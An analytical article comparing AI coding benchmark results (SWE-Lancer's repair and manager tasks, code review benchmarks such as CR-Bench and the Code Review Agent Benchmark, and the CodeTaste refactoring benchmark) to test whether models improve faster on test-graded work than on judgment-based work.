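| o4-mini, no browsing | $56,375 | at most $14,250 |
| o3, no browsing | $86,100 (new dataset) | less than o1 (original dataset) |
| o3, browsing, trained not to refuse requests | 55%; $76,250 (new dataset) | less than o1 (original dataset) |

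Comparisons between rows need to account for the dataset change. The April card reports that o4-mini earned $56,375 on IC tasks, while OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), published after the change, reports $66,000. The same model earned about 17% more even though less money was available, but other settings may also have differed between the runs.

Among the models that OpenAI scored on the original dataset, scores rose much faster on the test-graded IC tasks than on the manager tasks. From GPT-4o to deep research, the IC score rose by 38 points and the manager score by 14. Chance in the selection of tasks is unlikely to explain this 24-point difference, which has a standard error of between 5 and 6 points given 237 IC tasks and about 265 manager tasks. Raw points somewhat overstate the IC tasks' relative improvement, because a model can pick the right proposal by guessing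 but can hardly pass a browser test that way.

GPT-4.5 came mainly from more pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. OpenAI presents it as an alternative to its reasoning models, such as o1 and deep research, which it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 12 points on IC tasks and by 7 on manager tasks. Deep research then beat GPT-4.5 by 26 points on IC tasks but by only 7 on manager tasks. As the claim about checkable rewards predicts, more pre-training seems to have helped with both kinds of task, while the reasoning model's extra advantage was mostly on IC tasks, which are graded by tests.

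The result for o1 fits less well. OpenAI calls GPT-4.5's scores a slight improvement on o1's at both writing code and choosing proposals, so o1 had presumably overtaken GPT-4o at both, by margins similar to GPT-4.5's. The reinforcement learning used to train o1 didn't prevent it from improving on both tasks.

Part of deep research's IC score may also come from its tools. On a benchmark of machine learning competitions in the same system card, OpenAI gave deep research an internal scaffold designed for editing files and debugging over many rounds, and gave the other models a different scaffold. If OpenAI did something similar on SWE-Lancer, the scaffold would have helped much more with repairing an app than with choosing a proposal.

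OpenAI's hiring questions show the same kind of split. The set contains 18 coding problems, graded by unit tests, and multiple-choice questions about machine learning. On the coding problems, GPT-4.5 scored 79%, and o3 and o4-mini later came close to 100%. On the multiple-choice questions, o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 all scored 80%, and OpenAI found that later models did about as well. The multiple-choice scores can't have stopped rising because the answers are impossible to reward, since multiple-choice questions are among the easiest tasks to turn into a checkable reward. Some of the questions may have bad answers in the key, or may depend on knowledge that extra reasoning can't supply.

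### The argument from o3's manager results

In response to the April 2025 card, a commenter in an online forum made a stronger version of the claim about rewards. The commenter pointed out that OpenAI's newer reasoning models had improved on the IC tasks, as one would expect for work that reinforcement learning can reward, but much less uniformly on the manager tasks. By the commenter's reading of the chart, o1 and even the older GPT-4o earned more than o3 by choosing proposals. The commenter inferred that reinforcement learning had made o3 better at the tasks it rewards but weakened the general ability o3 had gained from pre-training.

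OpenAI's text supports part of this. OpenAI writes that o1 "remains the highest earning model" on manager tasks, so o3 did earn less than o1. According to the February card, GPT-4.5 had earned more than either. Difficulty alone would not easily explain why a newer and generally more capable model fell behind its predecessor at choosing between proposals, since the tasks had not become harder.

But the comparison is based on dollars earned, and ranking models by dollars can reverse their ranking by tasks solved. In the revised card, o3 with browsing has the highest accuracy of any model on IC tasks, at 55%, but earns almost $10,000 less than o3 without browsing. A few expensive jobs can account for a gap that large. The commenter acknowledged that the dollar measure was controversial.

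Three months later, OpenAI corrected the dollar results and removed the sentence about o1 earning the most on manager tasks from the revised card. The regression may remain in the corrected results, but an argument based on the April chart relies on single runs of a dataset with known faults.

### Why o4-mini earned so little by choosing

o4-mini had the largest difference between the two halves. In the April card, it earned $56,375 on IC tasks, more than GPT-4.5, but at most $14,250 on manager tasks, about a tenth of what GPT-4.5 earned on them. Taken at face value, these results suggest that o4-mini can repair software but can't judge other people's plans for repairing it.

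OpenAI has given two explanations for the o4-mini models' low scores. In April, it wrote that o4-mini often misidentified the cause of the bug and so missed the proposal that fixed it most completely. In the July revision, it attributed the low scores to the models not following the submission format, and expected that better prompting or tooling might raise them. A model that breaks the format gets no credit even if it has chosen the right proposal.

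The size of the shortfall favours the second explanation. GPT-4.5 chose correctly on 44% of manager tasks and earned $144,500. If o4-mini's correct picks were worth about as much on average, its $14,250 corresponds to a little over 4% of tasks. Picking at random would do better unless the typical job had more than about 23 proposals. A model that misdiagnoses bugs might choose plausible but wrong proposals often enough to score somewhat below chance, but it would be surprising for it to miss the right answer more than 95% of the time. Answers that the grader could not read would easily produce such a low score.

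Even the April explanation would do little to support the claim about rewards. Every IC task involves finding the cause of a bug, and training on tests should reward that skill directly. If o4-mini was bad at it, the weakness was in diagnosis rather than in taste or judgement about design. It would then be unclear why the same weakness did so little damage when o4-mini wrote the repairs itself, though being able to run and revise code might explain some of that.

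The April card is not a careful source on this point. Its paragraph on SWE-Lancer claims that all models perform better on manager tasks than on IC tasks, but two sentences later it reports that o4-mini earned about four times as much on IC tasks as on manager tasks. The February card makes the same general claim, which was true of the models OpenAI discussed there.

OpenAI reported no such formatting problem for o3. The correction therefore removes the most dramatic example of the pattern but does not explain o3's result.

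### A rerun of GPT-4o

Differences in test conditions can change scores by as much as the gains at issue. When Inspect Evals ran GPT-4o on 100 manager tasks, the model chose correctly on 46%, compared with 37% in the original paper. That 9-point difference is larger than the 7-point lead GPT-4.5 had over GPT-4o, and it leaves GPT-4o only 5 points behind deep research.

Some of the difference between the two GPT-4o results could be chance, since its standard error is about 6 points and the 100 tasks may have been easier than the rest. Differences in the prompt or the tools may also have contributed. On the IC half, Inspect Evals ran only 19 tasks and GPT-4o solved one, which is consistent with the original 8%.

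The rerun undermines any argument based on small differences on the manager tasks, including a modest shortfall of o3 against o1. It also doesn't show that models were improving faster at choosing between proposals. If GPT-4o's true score is 46% and deep research's 51% is also right, the manager half improved by only 5 points, which is 33 points less than the IC half improved, rather than 24. But deep research might also have scored higher under the new conditions, and we can't tell from a rerun of one model. The 38-point rise in the IC half is far too large for this kind of variation to explain.

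### An answer key that could have been a reward

The forum commenter acknowledged that the manager tasks have verifiable answers, so a developer could have trained on them. At most, the results suggest that models improved on the tasks that OpenAI rewarded. OpenAI has not disclosed whether those tasks included choosing between proposals.

A developer might have neglected such tasks for practical reasons. Any project with good tests can supply coding problems, but a manager task needs several competing proposals for one job and a record of which one won. The reward would also be less informative. If a job has four proposals and the model picks blindly, it will match the manager about twice in eight attempts. The update rule, which weights attempts by their reward, will strengthen the reasoning behind both lucky picks, just as it would strengthen two working repairs. The luck averages out over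 many tasks, so a model can still learn from choices, but it should need more examples to learn the same amount. Under this explanation, the manager half lagged because its rewards were scarce and noisy, and a developer could speed it up by collecting more of them.

Conversely, a model may know the answer without judging anything, because the manager's choice and the merged code are both public on GitHub. OpenAI checked how models with browsing worked on the benchmark and found that they did not search for solutions to the specific tasks. But the models may have already seen solutions in training, which could inflate the scores in either half of the benchmark.

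### Coding scores without manager scores since August 2025

OpenAI's later announcements report results only for the IC tasks, so they don't show whether results on the manager tasks caught up once models became better at diagnosing bugs, or kept falling behind. In August 2025, OpenAI listed IC earnings of $112,000 for GPT-5, $86,000 for o3 and $34,000 for GPT-4.1, but not the percentage of tasks solved. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) returned to percentages, giving 69.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 74.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

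The December scores exclude 40 of the 237 IC tasks because they would not run on OpenAI's systems. GPT-5.2 solved about 147 of the remaining 197, so its score on all 237 could have been anywhere from 62%, if it had failed every excluded task, to 79%, if it had solved them all. Even 62% is well above deep research's 46% from February, so performance on the IC tasks clearly kept improving through 2025, though the exact pace is uncertain. A secondary comparison lists GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI announced in February 2026 in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex*, at 81.4% on the IC tasks and GPT-5.2 at 74.6%, the same as its December score.

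One later score might include the manager half. LLM Stats' *SWE-Lancer*, a leaderboard that collects scores from elsewhere, lists GPT-5.1 Codex at 66.3% and GPT-4.5 at 37.3%, and labels both as scores on the whole benchmark. GPT-4.5's figure matches neither its IC score nor its manager score, but it is almost exactly the share of the available money that GPT-4.5 earned across both halves ($41,625 plus $144,500, or 37.2% of $500,800). If the score for GPT-5.1 Codex is also a share of the money from both halves, it includes a manager result. But 66.3% is close to the 69.7% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.1 Thinking on IC tasks, so the leaderboard more likely compares an IC score for the new model with combined earnings for the old one, which would make the apparent 29-point rise meaningless.

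The July 2025 revision of the o3 and o4-mini card appears to be the last place where OpenAI reported the manager half separately. OpenAI gave no reason for leaving it out of the two launch announcements. The scores may have been disappointing, but OpenAI may also have lost confidence in the answer key, or left the manager half out because both announcements list the benchmark under coding, where a test of choosing between proposals fits poorly. The omission is not evidence of slow progress, but it means the comparison has paired scores only for models up to early 2025, while the IC scores continue into 2026.

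The effort of running the manager tasks is unlikely to be the obstacle. Grading one only requires comparing the model's pick with the recorded one, and the 265 manager tasks are public, so anyone with access to a current model could run them. IC tasks take more work to grade. In the version that Inspect Evals maintains, a single round of rebuilding the app and running the browser tests takes three to four minutes, and three of the 198 IC tasks are too faulty to use.

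## Code review benchmarks

Code review is more open-ended than SWE-Lancer's manager tasks, in which the model picks from a short list of proposals. A reviewer reads a proposed change, works out what is wrong with it, if anything, and explains the problem well enough for the author to fix it. Grading a review therefore normally requires judgment, but researchers have found several ways to score reviews automatically, and the same model can do very well or poorly depending on the scoring method.

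### What a reviewer does

*A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 99 papers published between 2015 and 2025. It describes review as a cycle that starts with deciding which changes deserve attention. The reviewer then gathers background, such as the related issue and the history of the affected files, and looks for faulty logic, departures from the project's standards and new risks. The code's author revises it in response to the reviewer's comments, and the cycle repeats until the reviewer is satisfied.

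Since large language models arrived, research has concentrated on writing review comments. Khan and colleagues count 14 datasets about understanding a change from before that time and only one since. Nearly 60% of the newer datasets concern the review itself. Models now usually read a change and comment on it in one process.

### Four ways to score a review

The oldest method measures text overlap. Metrics such as BLEU count the short runs of words that a model's comment shares with a human's. These metrics are easy to compute, but they fail when two reviewers make the same point in different words. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan et al., 2026) gives an example from python-telegram-bot, a library for building chat bots. A pull request added a check on a keyboard's layout that looked inside the first row before confirming that it was a row. A human reviewer pointed out that the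 input `[1]` would cause an exception. OpenAI's Codex raised the same objection and named the same input, yet its comment scored 0 out of 100 on BLEU and only 55 on a metric that compares meanings through learned vectors.

A model judge can read both comments and decide whether they describe the same problem, even when the wording differs. It may still be unclear what should count as the same. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a human reviewer wanted a database field to have no length limit, because users might run out of its 200 characters. Claude Code also noticed the limit, but suggested raising it or documenting it. A model judge counted this as a match, but Zhang and colleagues count it as a miss, because a higher limit leaves the underlying problem in place. Either verdict is reasonable, depending on whether the benchmark is meant to grade the diagnosis or the proposed fix.

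People can rate review comments without comparing them to a reference comment. In *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models*, Heumüller and Ortmeier (2025) used 280 short requests from a forum where programmers ask strangers to review their code. Four judges ranked a comment by GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside the three human comments with the most votes. They ranked the model's comments above the human ones, including answers the askers had accepted. This is limited evidence that a model now several generations old already reviewed code better than people, which would leave later models little room to improve on this measure. The requests were at most 1,000 characters long and needed no knowledge of a wider project. Heumüller and Ortmeier also warn that the model's polished prose may have swayed the judges, although they had told the judges to ignore style.

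In the newest method, Zhang and colleagues had a model write an executable test for each human review comment. Each test had to fail on the original pull request and pass on the corrected code. To grade a reviewer, they give its comments to a coding agent, which revises the pull request without seeing the tests, and then run the tests on the revision. In the keyboard example, the test calls the function with `[1]` and requires the answer `False`. The agent passed this test after reading Codex's comment, even though the comment had a BLEU score of zero. Khan and colleagues had listed the lack of such runtime evaluation among the field's main gaps. The method makes review a test-graded task, so a developer could also use the result as a checkable reward.

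### How an incomplete reference hides progress

All of these methods except human ratings compare the model's comments with a reference, usually the comments that humans happened to leave. Recall is the share of the reference comments that the model also makes. Precision is the share of the model's comments that match the reference.

Suppose human reviewers left 10 comments on a set of pull requests and a model leaves 20, 4 of which match human comments. Its recall is 4/10, or 40%, and its precision is 4/20, or 20%. If an expert then finds that 8 of the 16 unmatched comments are valid points the human reviewers missed, the model has 12 valid comments out of 20, so its precision is really 60%.

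The recall figure is also misleading, because the benchmark counts only the problems that the humans commented on. If the 8 additional problems are all different and the 10 human comments are all valid, there are 18 known problems. The model found 12 of them (67%) and the humans found 10 (56%), but the benchmark would give the model 40% and the humans 100%.

Measured precision is the product of two quantities,

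$$P_{\text{measured}} = P_{\text{true}} \times h,$$

where $h$ is the share of the model's valid comments that the human reviewers also made. In the example, $h$ is 4/12 and the product is 60% × 1/3 = 20%. Imagine that a newer model also leaves 20 comments and matches 4, but that 14 of its other 16 are valid. Its true precision is 90%. But $h$ has fallen to 4/18, so measured precision is still 20% and measured recall is still 40%. The number of useless comments has dropped from 8 to 2 without any change in the benchmark scores. A repair benchmark is less exposed to this problem, because any patch that passes the tests counts, including one that nobody had thought of.

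One remedy is to enlarge the reference set. *AACR-Bench* (2026) has 1,505 expert-verified comments on 200 pull requests, some from human reviewers and some from models. This helps with current models, but a future model will still lose precision if it finds a problem that both the humans and the older models missed.

### Defects that human reviewers let through

*CR-Bench* has an unusually small reference of one defect per pull request. To build it, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) took bugs from SWE-bench and traced the lines each golden patch repaired to the pull request that first introduced them. They kept only bugs that came from a single pull request and that a model classified as catchable by a careful reviewer, which left 584 tasks, including 174 from SWE-bench Verified. The agent reviews the pull request that introduced the bug, and a model judge labels each comment as a hit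 on that bug, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise.

In the March 2026 results, the agents' precision was 3% to 5%, while the judge rated 48% to 84% of their comments useful. The low precision results mostly from the benchmark's design. GPT-5.2's recall and precision imply that it left about 1,320 comments on the 174 pull requests when it reviewed each in a single pass. Even if exactly one comment had identified each known bug, its precision would have been only 13%.

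*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, November 2026) dropped precision as a metric. It reported the share of known defects that an agent detects and the share of its comments that are useful. It again tested agents that review in one pass and agents that criticise and revise their own review (Reflexion). Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as a judge both times, so the results can be compared directly.

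| Agent | Defects detected, March | Defects detected, November | Useful comments, March | Useful comments, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 27.0% | 26.4% | 83.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.2, Reflexion | 32.8% | 32.2% | 66.1% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 18.4% | 21.3% | 74.3% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, Reflexion | 27.6% | 28.2% | 47.7% | 78.5% |

Between March and November, the detection rates barely changed, but the usefulness rates for Reflexion rose by 23 and 31 points. In March, Pereira and colleagues concluded that agents find more bugs but also produce more noise. In November, however, Reflexion improved both detection and usefulness for every model. A more lenient judge probably does not explain the whole rise, since the single-pass figures hardly changed, so the Reflexion agents were probably writing different comments. The higher usefulness rates do not represent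 progress since March, because the models were the same.

The share of comments rated useful also depends heavily on the judge. When three models judged the same comments from single-pass GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 labelled 96% of them useful, Claude Sonnet 4.5 75% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 37%. Three experienced developers also labelled 60 comments, and each pair of developers agreed on between 48% and 75% of them. With labels this inconsistent, even a perfect reviewer would agree with them well below 100% of the time.

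The best agents detected about a third of the known defects. The original human reviewers would score close to zero by construction, because these pull requests had all been merged after the reviewers either missed the defects or let them pass. Some of the agents' detections may come from memory, since the later fixes are public. However, the agents were also at a disadvantage because they could not run code or use tools.

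### Problems that human reviewers caught

The *Code Review Agent Benchmark* has the opposite bias. Its tests come from problems that human reviewers raised, and it gives those reviewers a score of 100%. Zhang and colleagues started with 1,313 comments, removed questions, praise and matters that no test could verify, and obtained working tests for 481. They then discarded every comment that didn't lead their coding agent to a passing revision, which left 234 comments on 184 pull requests. The human score therefore results from how the comments were selected and doesn't measure how well people review.

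| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Behavioural tests passed | Structural tests passed | All tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin Review | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

At least one of the four tools led to a pass on 41.5% of the tests. Only 42 of the tests are behavioural, meaning they run the code and check what it does. The other 192 are structural and inspect the source text for a particular change. The test for the database field, for example, requires the type of field that the human reviewer named. Three of the tools tied on the behavioural tests, at 16 out of 42. Nearly all the difference between the tools comes from the structural tests, where those that left more comments did better. The review may also have contributed little to some passes,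 since a capable agent could fix a problem unprompted while revising the code. The comparison does not include an agent that revised the code without comments.

Zhang and colleagues read 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests and judged 84% of them useful. If each test that Claude Code passed corresponds to one comment, 75 of its 1,336 comments matched the reference, a measured precision of about 6%. The gap between measured and true precision is even larger here than in the worked example. "Useful" is a looser standard than "correct and important", but the low pass rates clearly don't mean that most of the comments were bad.

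The tools did best on concerns raised by human reviewers about robustness and correct behaviour, and worst on those about design and documentation. For maintainability, pass rates ranged from 7.9% to 27.0%. The claim about checkable rewards predicts this pattern, but so does missing context, the explanation Zhang and colleagues favour. In one project, a reviewer asked the author to detect a certain environment the way the rest of the code did. Someone who had seen only the change would have no reason to object.

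### Small models, synthetic bugs and faulty labels

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, compared five models from four companies in June 2026, at prices that differed by up to 15 times. The models reviewed 100 short changes into which a program had inserted a known bug, and 50 real pull requests. A program matched findings to the reference by file, type and line number, and Claude Opus 4.6 decided the unclear cases. Scores are given as F1, the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$,

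$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small, cheap model, scored 36.5% over all 150 samples. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 34.3% at about three times the cost. Haiku scored higher mainly because it commented more, with 186 findings to Sonnet's 135. Sonnet's findings were more often right, and it led by 54.3% to 48.5% when the most serious bugs were given more weight.

Kumar and colleagues emphasise that Haiku's F1 was 84.7% on the synthetic bugs and 6.6% on the real pull requests. The drop probably has more to do with the labels than with the models. The real pull requests were merged bug fixes, and a program labelled the lines that each fix removed or changed as the location of the bug. The description suggests that the models read those fixes as submitted. If so, the new code no longer contained the bug, and a reviewer who found nothing wrong would have been right.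 On the Martian Code Review Benchmark, which uses real pull requests with comments selected by people, Haiku scored 36.4%, more than five times its score on the merged bug fixes.

The detailed results need care for other reasons too. F1 fell steeply as changes got longer, but every change of fewer than 10 lines was synthetic and every one of more than 50 lines was real, so the effects of length and labelling can't be separated. When Haiku's findings were combined with another model's, recall appeared to fall (with Sonnet, from 29.3% to 22.6%). Adding findings can't reduce the number of bugs found, so the combined figures must have been calculated differently.

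### Benchmarks from companies that sell reviewers

An employee of VibeOps, which sells automated code review, co-wrote *Bigger Isn't Always Better*. All five models received a prompt that the company had written for its own product, so the results measure how well each model follows those instructions. Haiku's lead over Sonnet did hold up on the Martian benchmark, which VibeOps doesn't run.

When a company that sells a code review tool publishes a benchmark, it chooses the pull requests, the reference comments, the judge and the settings for its competitors' tools. Even defensible choices can favour the kinds of problem its own product was built to find. Qodo, the company behind PR-Agent, has published such a benchmark. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports that its developers' tool of the same name achieves the best F1 with every model they tried. Companies can also measure how developers respond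 to a reviewer in daily use, as Atlassian does, but outsiders can't repeat such measurements.

Published scores vary widely with these choices. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, note that the best tool scores between 73% and 77% on Code Review Bench, compared with 32% on the *Code Review Agent Benchmark*. They also warn that vendors' benchmarks can be self-serving. The gap of over 40 points could arise without bias, since the tasks and references differ, but a vendor who can choose between such designs could pick one that produces a much higher score.

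### What AI reviewers miss in agent instruction files

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues studied reviews of agent instruction files, text files such as AGENTS.md that tell a coding agent which commands to run and which conventions to follow in a repository. No compiler or test suite can show that a rule in such a file is necessary or up to date, so reviewers must rely almost entirely on judgment. Of 2,870 pull requests that changed an instruction file, 71.9% received no substantive review of that change.

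Yang and colleagues collected 1,912 hand-verified concerns that human reviewers had raised on 446 pull requests. They gave three AI reviewers the same changes, along with the full repository. Two people judged whether each AI review covered each human concern and had to support every match with an exact quotation.

| Type of human concern | Number | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
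| Something the agent needs is missing | 648 | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| A stated fact is wrong | 199 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| A command, path or link doesn't work | 134 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| The content is trivial | 146 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The rule shouldn't exist | 98 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| The text refers to something that never existed | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All types, including others | 1,912 | 75 (3.9%) | 62 (3.2%) | 25 (1.3%) |

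Together the three reviewers covered only 6.9% of the concerns. The missed concerns mattered, since authors had acted on 71% of them, compared with 55% of the concerns that at least one reviewer caught.

In Yang and colleagues' study, AI reviewers did very badly both on questions with checkable answers and on questions with no external answer, such as whether a rule is worth having. They missed at least 93% of the broken commands and links and all 38 references to things that never existed, many of which a search of the repository could have exposed. OpenCode and Claude Code each caught 5 of the 98 objections that a rule shouldn't exist, about the same rate as for broken commands. Yang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers overlook questions with no external answer, but given these similar rates, the study isn't good evidence that models are particularly weak where no reward can be computed.

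Cursory reviews explain part of the result. Almost a third of Codex's reviews were shorter than 600 characters and didn't address the instructions. These products were built to review code, and prompting them specifically to look for problems in the instructions might have changed their behaviour considerably.

Yang and colleagues rule out missing context as the cause because the reviewers had the whole repository. But the researchers had trimmed the project's history and turned off web access to prevent leaks of the answers. They recommend that future reviewers search past pull requests and issue discussions to learn a project's norms, so the experiment withheld some of the context that they consider necessary.

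One of Yang and colleagues' examples of AI error also shows how an answer key can go out of date. A human reviewer had confirmed that Java 21 was the current long-term support version, but Codex and Claude Code both said it was Java 25. Yang and colleagues describe Java 25 as an invented version, but it is a real long-term support release. It came out in September 2025, before the models were tested but presumably after the human's review.

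### Whether good repairers are good reviewers

If training on tests teaches general engineering skill, models that repair code well should also review it well. Pereira and colleagues used this expectation to check CR-Bench-v2, and the models ranked roughly as predicted. Averaged over the three judges, single-pass GPT-5.2 detected 28.9% of the defects, GPT-5-mini detected 23.4%, and the smaller open models Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B detected 14.0% and 7.1%.

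The order is less stable among the stronger models. With Reflexion, GPT-5-mini detected 33.7% of the defects and GPT-5.2 detected 33.0%, so the change of procedure removed the larger model's lead. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) ranks seven models on another benchmark, MCR-Bench. Claude Haiku 4.5 comes first with an F1 of 55.1%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 54.2%. Haiku again had higher recall and lower precision than GPT-5.2. Qwen3 Max comes last with 35.7%, but its F1 was 15.3% on C# and around 40% on the other four languages. The low C# score looks more like a technical fault than a weakness in reviewing.

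Models that are much better at repairing code therefore also seem to be better at reviewing it. Among models of similar strength, the review ranking depends more on how readily each model comments, which a developer or user can change with a prompt. A firmer conclusion would require both repair and review scores, measured under similar conditions, for more than the four to seven models in these comparisons. The relationship is harder to assess in commercial products. Google's Gemini Code Assist, whose underlying model is undisclosed, detected only 8.1% of the defects in CR-Bench-v2, although the judges found 78% of its comments useful on average.

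### Scores by release date

No benchmark described here has been used to score one developer's successive flagship models over a year or more, as SWE-bench Verified was for repair. The closest comparisons cover two models each, and only one compares models from the same line.

| Benchmark | Earlier model | Later model | Same line? | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-Bench-v2, single pass | GPT-5-mini (August 2025) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | No, different sizes | Detection from 23.4% to 28.9% |
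| CR-Bench-v2, Reflexion | GPT-5-mini (August 2025) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | No, different sizes | Detection from 33.7% to 33.0% |
| Martian, run by Kumar and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | No, different sizes | F1 from 36.4% to 27.1% |
| OpenCodeReview's comparison, with Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Opus 4.8 (by June 2026) | Yes | Precision from 7–8% to 16%; recall from 23–29% to 13% |

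In the rows with models of different sizes, progress over time can't be separated from the effect of size. The last row, from *OpenCodeReview*, comes closest to showing change across successive models. Its figures for Opus 4.6 are ranges because they also cover Qwen3.7-Max. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, precision roughly doubled while recall fell by about half. That is an improvement if false alarms matter more to a developer than missed bugs. On these figures, F1 rose from between 11% and 13% to about 14%.

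Such a small change could come from a different threshold for commenting, without any change in the ability to find bugs. If Opus 4.8 had stopped making valid comments that don't match the reference, its measured precision would have gone up even though its reviews had become less useful. A single step between two models released a few months apart is also too little evidence to establish a rate of improvement or compare it with the gains on test-graded repair.

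## Refactoring experiments

Tests can show that a refactoring preserved the code's behaviour, but not that it improved the structure or that the programmer chose the right part of the code to change. Assessing these requires the kind of judgement used in code review, but refactoring has one advantage as evidence because scores are available for several successive models from the same AI developer.

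### Two versions that pass the same tests

Suppose an online shop takes $10 off orders above $100, and its code works out the discount in two places:

```python
def quote(prices):
    total = sum(prices)
    if total > 100:
        total = total - 10
    return total

def invoice(prices, shipping):
    total = sum(prices)
    if total > 100:
        total = total - 10
    return total + shipping
```

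A developer notices the repetition and makes the second function call the first:

```python
def quote(prices):
    total = sum(prices)
    if total > 100:
        total = total - 10
    return total

def invoice(prices, shipping):
    return quote(prices) + shipping
```

For items costing $50 and $70 with $5 shipping, both versions quote $110 and invoice $115, so they pass the same tests. The second version is easier to maintain, because changing the discount takes one edit instead of two. But if the shop plans to give quotes and invoices different discounts, merging the discount code was a mistake, and the current tests can't detect it. Another developer might have moved the discount into a third function that both call, which would be just as good.

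An agent that leaves the code untouched passes every test, so it would earn the full reward if only tests counted. Researchers therefore need a second measure, and their results depend heavily on which one they choose.

### CodeTaste and the human refactoring as a standard

In *CodeTaste*, Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) used refactorings that developers had made in popular open-source projects. They searched GitHub records for commits (saved sets of changes) that edited at least 45 files and had messages suggesting a refactoring. The word "deduplicate" counted in a commit's favour, while "fix" ruled it out. They then removed documentation changes, commits of extreme size and highly repetitive edits, and had a small model score how likely the rest were to be real refactorings. From 640 candidates, they kept 100 for which they could build a working test environment and a valid set of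 checks.

The 100 tasks come from 87 projects in six programming languages. On average, the human change for a task edits about 92 files and 2,600 lines, compared with 33 lines for the golden patches in SWE-bench.

Each task comes in two versions. In the instructed version, the agent gets a detailed description of the refactoring, about 1,900 characters long, that a model wrote based on the human change. In the open version, it gets a description of about 38 characters that names only an area or a problem, such as "Improve internal organization and naming".

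To compare the agent's patch with the human one, Thillen and colleagues had a model write static analysis rules, patterns that a program can look for in source code without running it. An additive rule describes a pattern that the human change introduced, and a reductive rule describes one that it removed. The average task has 18 additive and 63 reductive rules. The alignment score of a patch $X$ is

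$$A(X) = \text{PASS}(X) \times \frac{\text{rules that } X \text{ satisfies}}{\text{all rules for the task}}.$$

$\text{PASS}(X)$ is 1 if the patch causes no major regression in the project's tests and 0 otherwise. To allow for tests that fail at random, Thillen and colleagues set the threshold for a major regression by running the tests five times on the code before the human change and five times on the code after it.

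In the shop example, one rule might require that `invoice` no longer contain the discount calculation, and another might require that it call `quote`. An agent that put the calculation in a third function, as the second developer did, would satisfy only the first rule and score 50%. If its patch broke the tests, it would score zero.

The table gives average alignment scores in percent, with the models in order of release. In the "with a plan" column, the agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a fresh run. In the last column, it wrote five plans, and a model with access to the human refactoring picked the plan closest to it.

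| Model | Released | Instructed | Open, direct | Open, with a plan | Open, best of five plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | July 2025 | 10.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 32.1 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | November 2025 | 34.4 | 7.2 | 9.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 69.6 | 7.9 | 15.1 | 20.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | March 2026 | 30.5 | 7.0 | 3.4 | 7.4 |

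Between September and December 2025, the best score on the instructed version more than doubled, while the best direct score on the open version rose by less than two points. This seems to fit the claim about rewards, which predicts fast gains in carrying out a specified change and almost none in deciding what to change. Thillen and colleagues also note that OpenAI reports training its models on large refactoring tasks but hasn't disclosed how it evaluates them.

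However, the models differ in much more than age. MiniMax M2.7 is the newest but scores below GPT-5.2 in every column, and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini is a smaller model than GPT-5.2. The direct scores also have margins of error of about four points, so a proportionally large gain could go undetected. With the best of five plans, GPT-5.2 scores twice as high as Claude Sonnet 4.5, about the same ratio as on the instructed version. The benchmark's public leaderboard, LogicStar's *CodeTaste*, still listed only these five models in November 2026, so it can't show whether later models have improved.

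GPT-5.2's lead on the instructed version also comes partly from breaking less code. It satisfied 89% of the rules, compared with 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the gap was wider on the tests. GPT-5.2's patches passed them on 76% of tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's on 43%. Thillen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 made targeted edits, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 often ran search-and-replace commands across the whole project.

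### When several refactorings would be acceptable

A low score on the open version could mean that agents judge code badly, or that they chose good refactorings other than the one the human chose. Suppose an agent always picks a sensible refactoring and carries it out as well as it does with instructions, but each task has $n$ equally sensible options. Ignoring partial credit, its expected score is the instructed score divided by $n$. For GPT-5.2,

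$$\frac{69.6\%}{n} = 7.9\% \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 9.$$

A large project could easily have nine reasonable ways to improve its organisation and naming, so an agent with excellent judgement could score as low as GPT-5.2 did.

The results with several plans don't fit this simple picture, though. When GPT-5.2 made one plan, its score was about 22% of its instructed score. If each plan had an independent 22% chance of matching the human choice, at least one of five would have matched 71% of the time ($1 - 0.78^5$), and picking that plan would have given a score of about 49%. The actual score with five plans was 20.6%. Some of the shortfall could come from the model that picked the plans, which chose the better of two in only 71% of the cases where Thillen and colleagues could check. The five plans may also have been similar. But the chance of a match probably varies a great deal between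 tasks, because some of the short instructions point to a single change and others barely indicate what to change.

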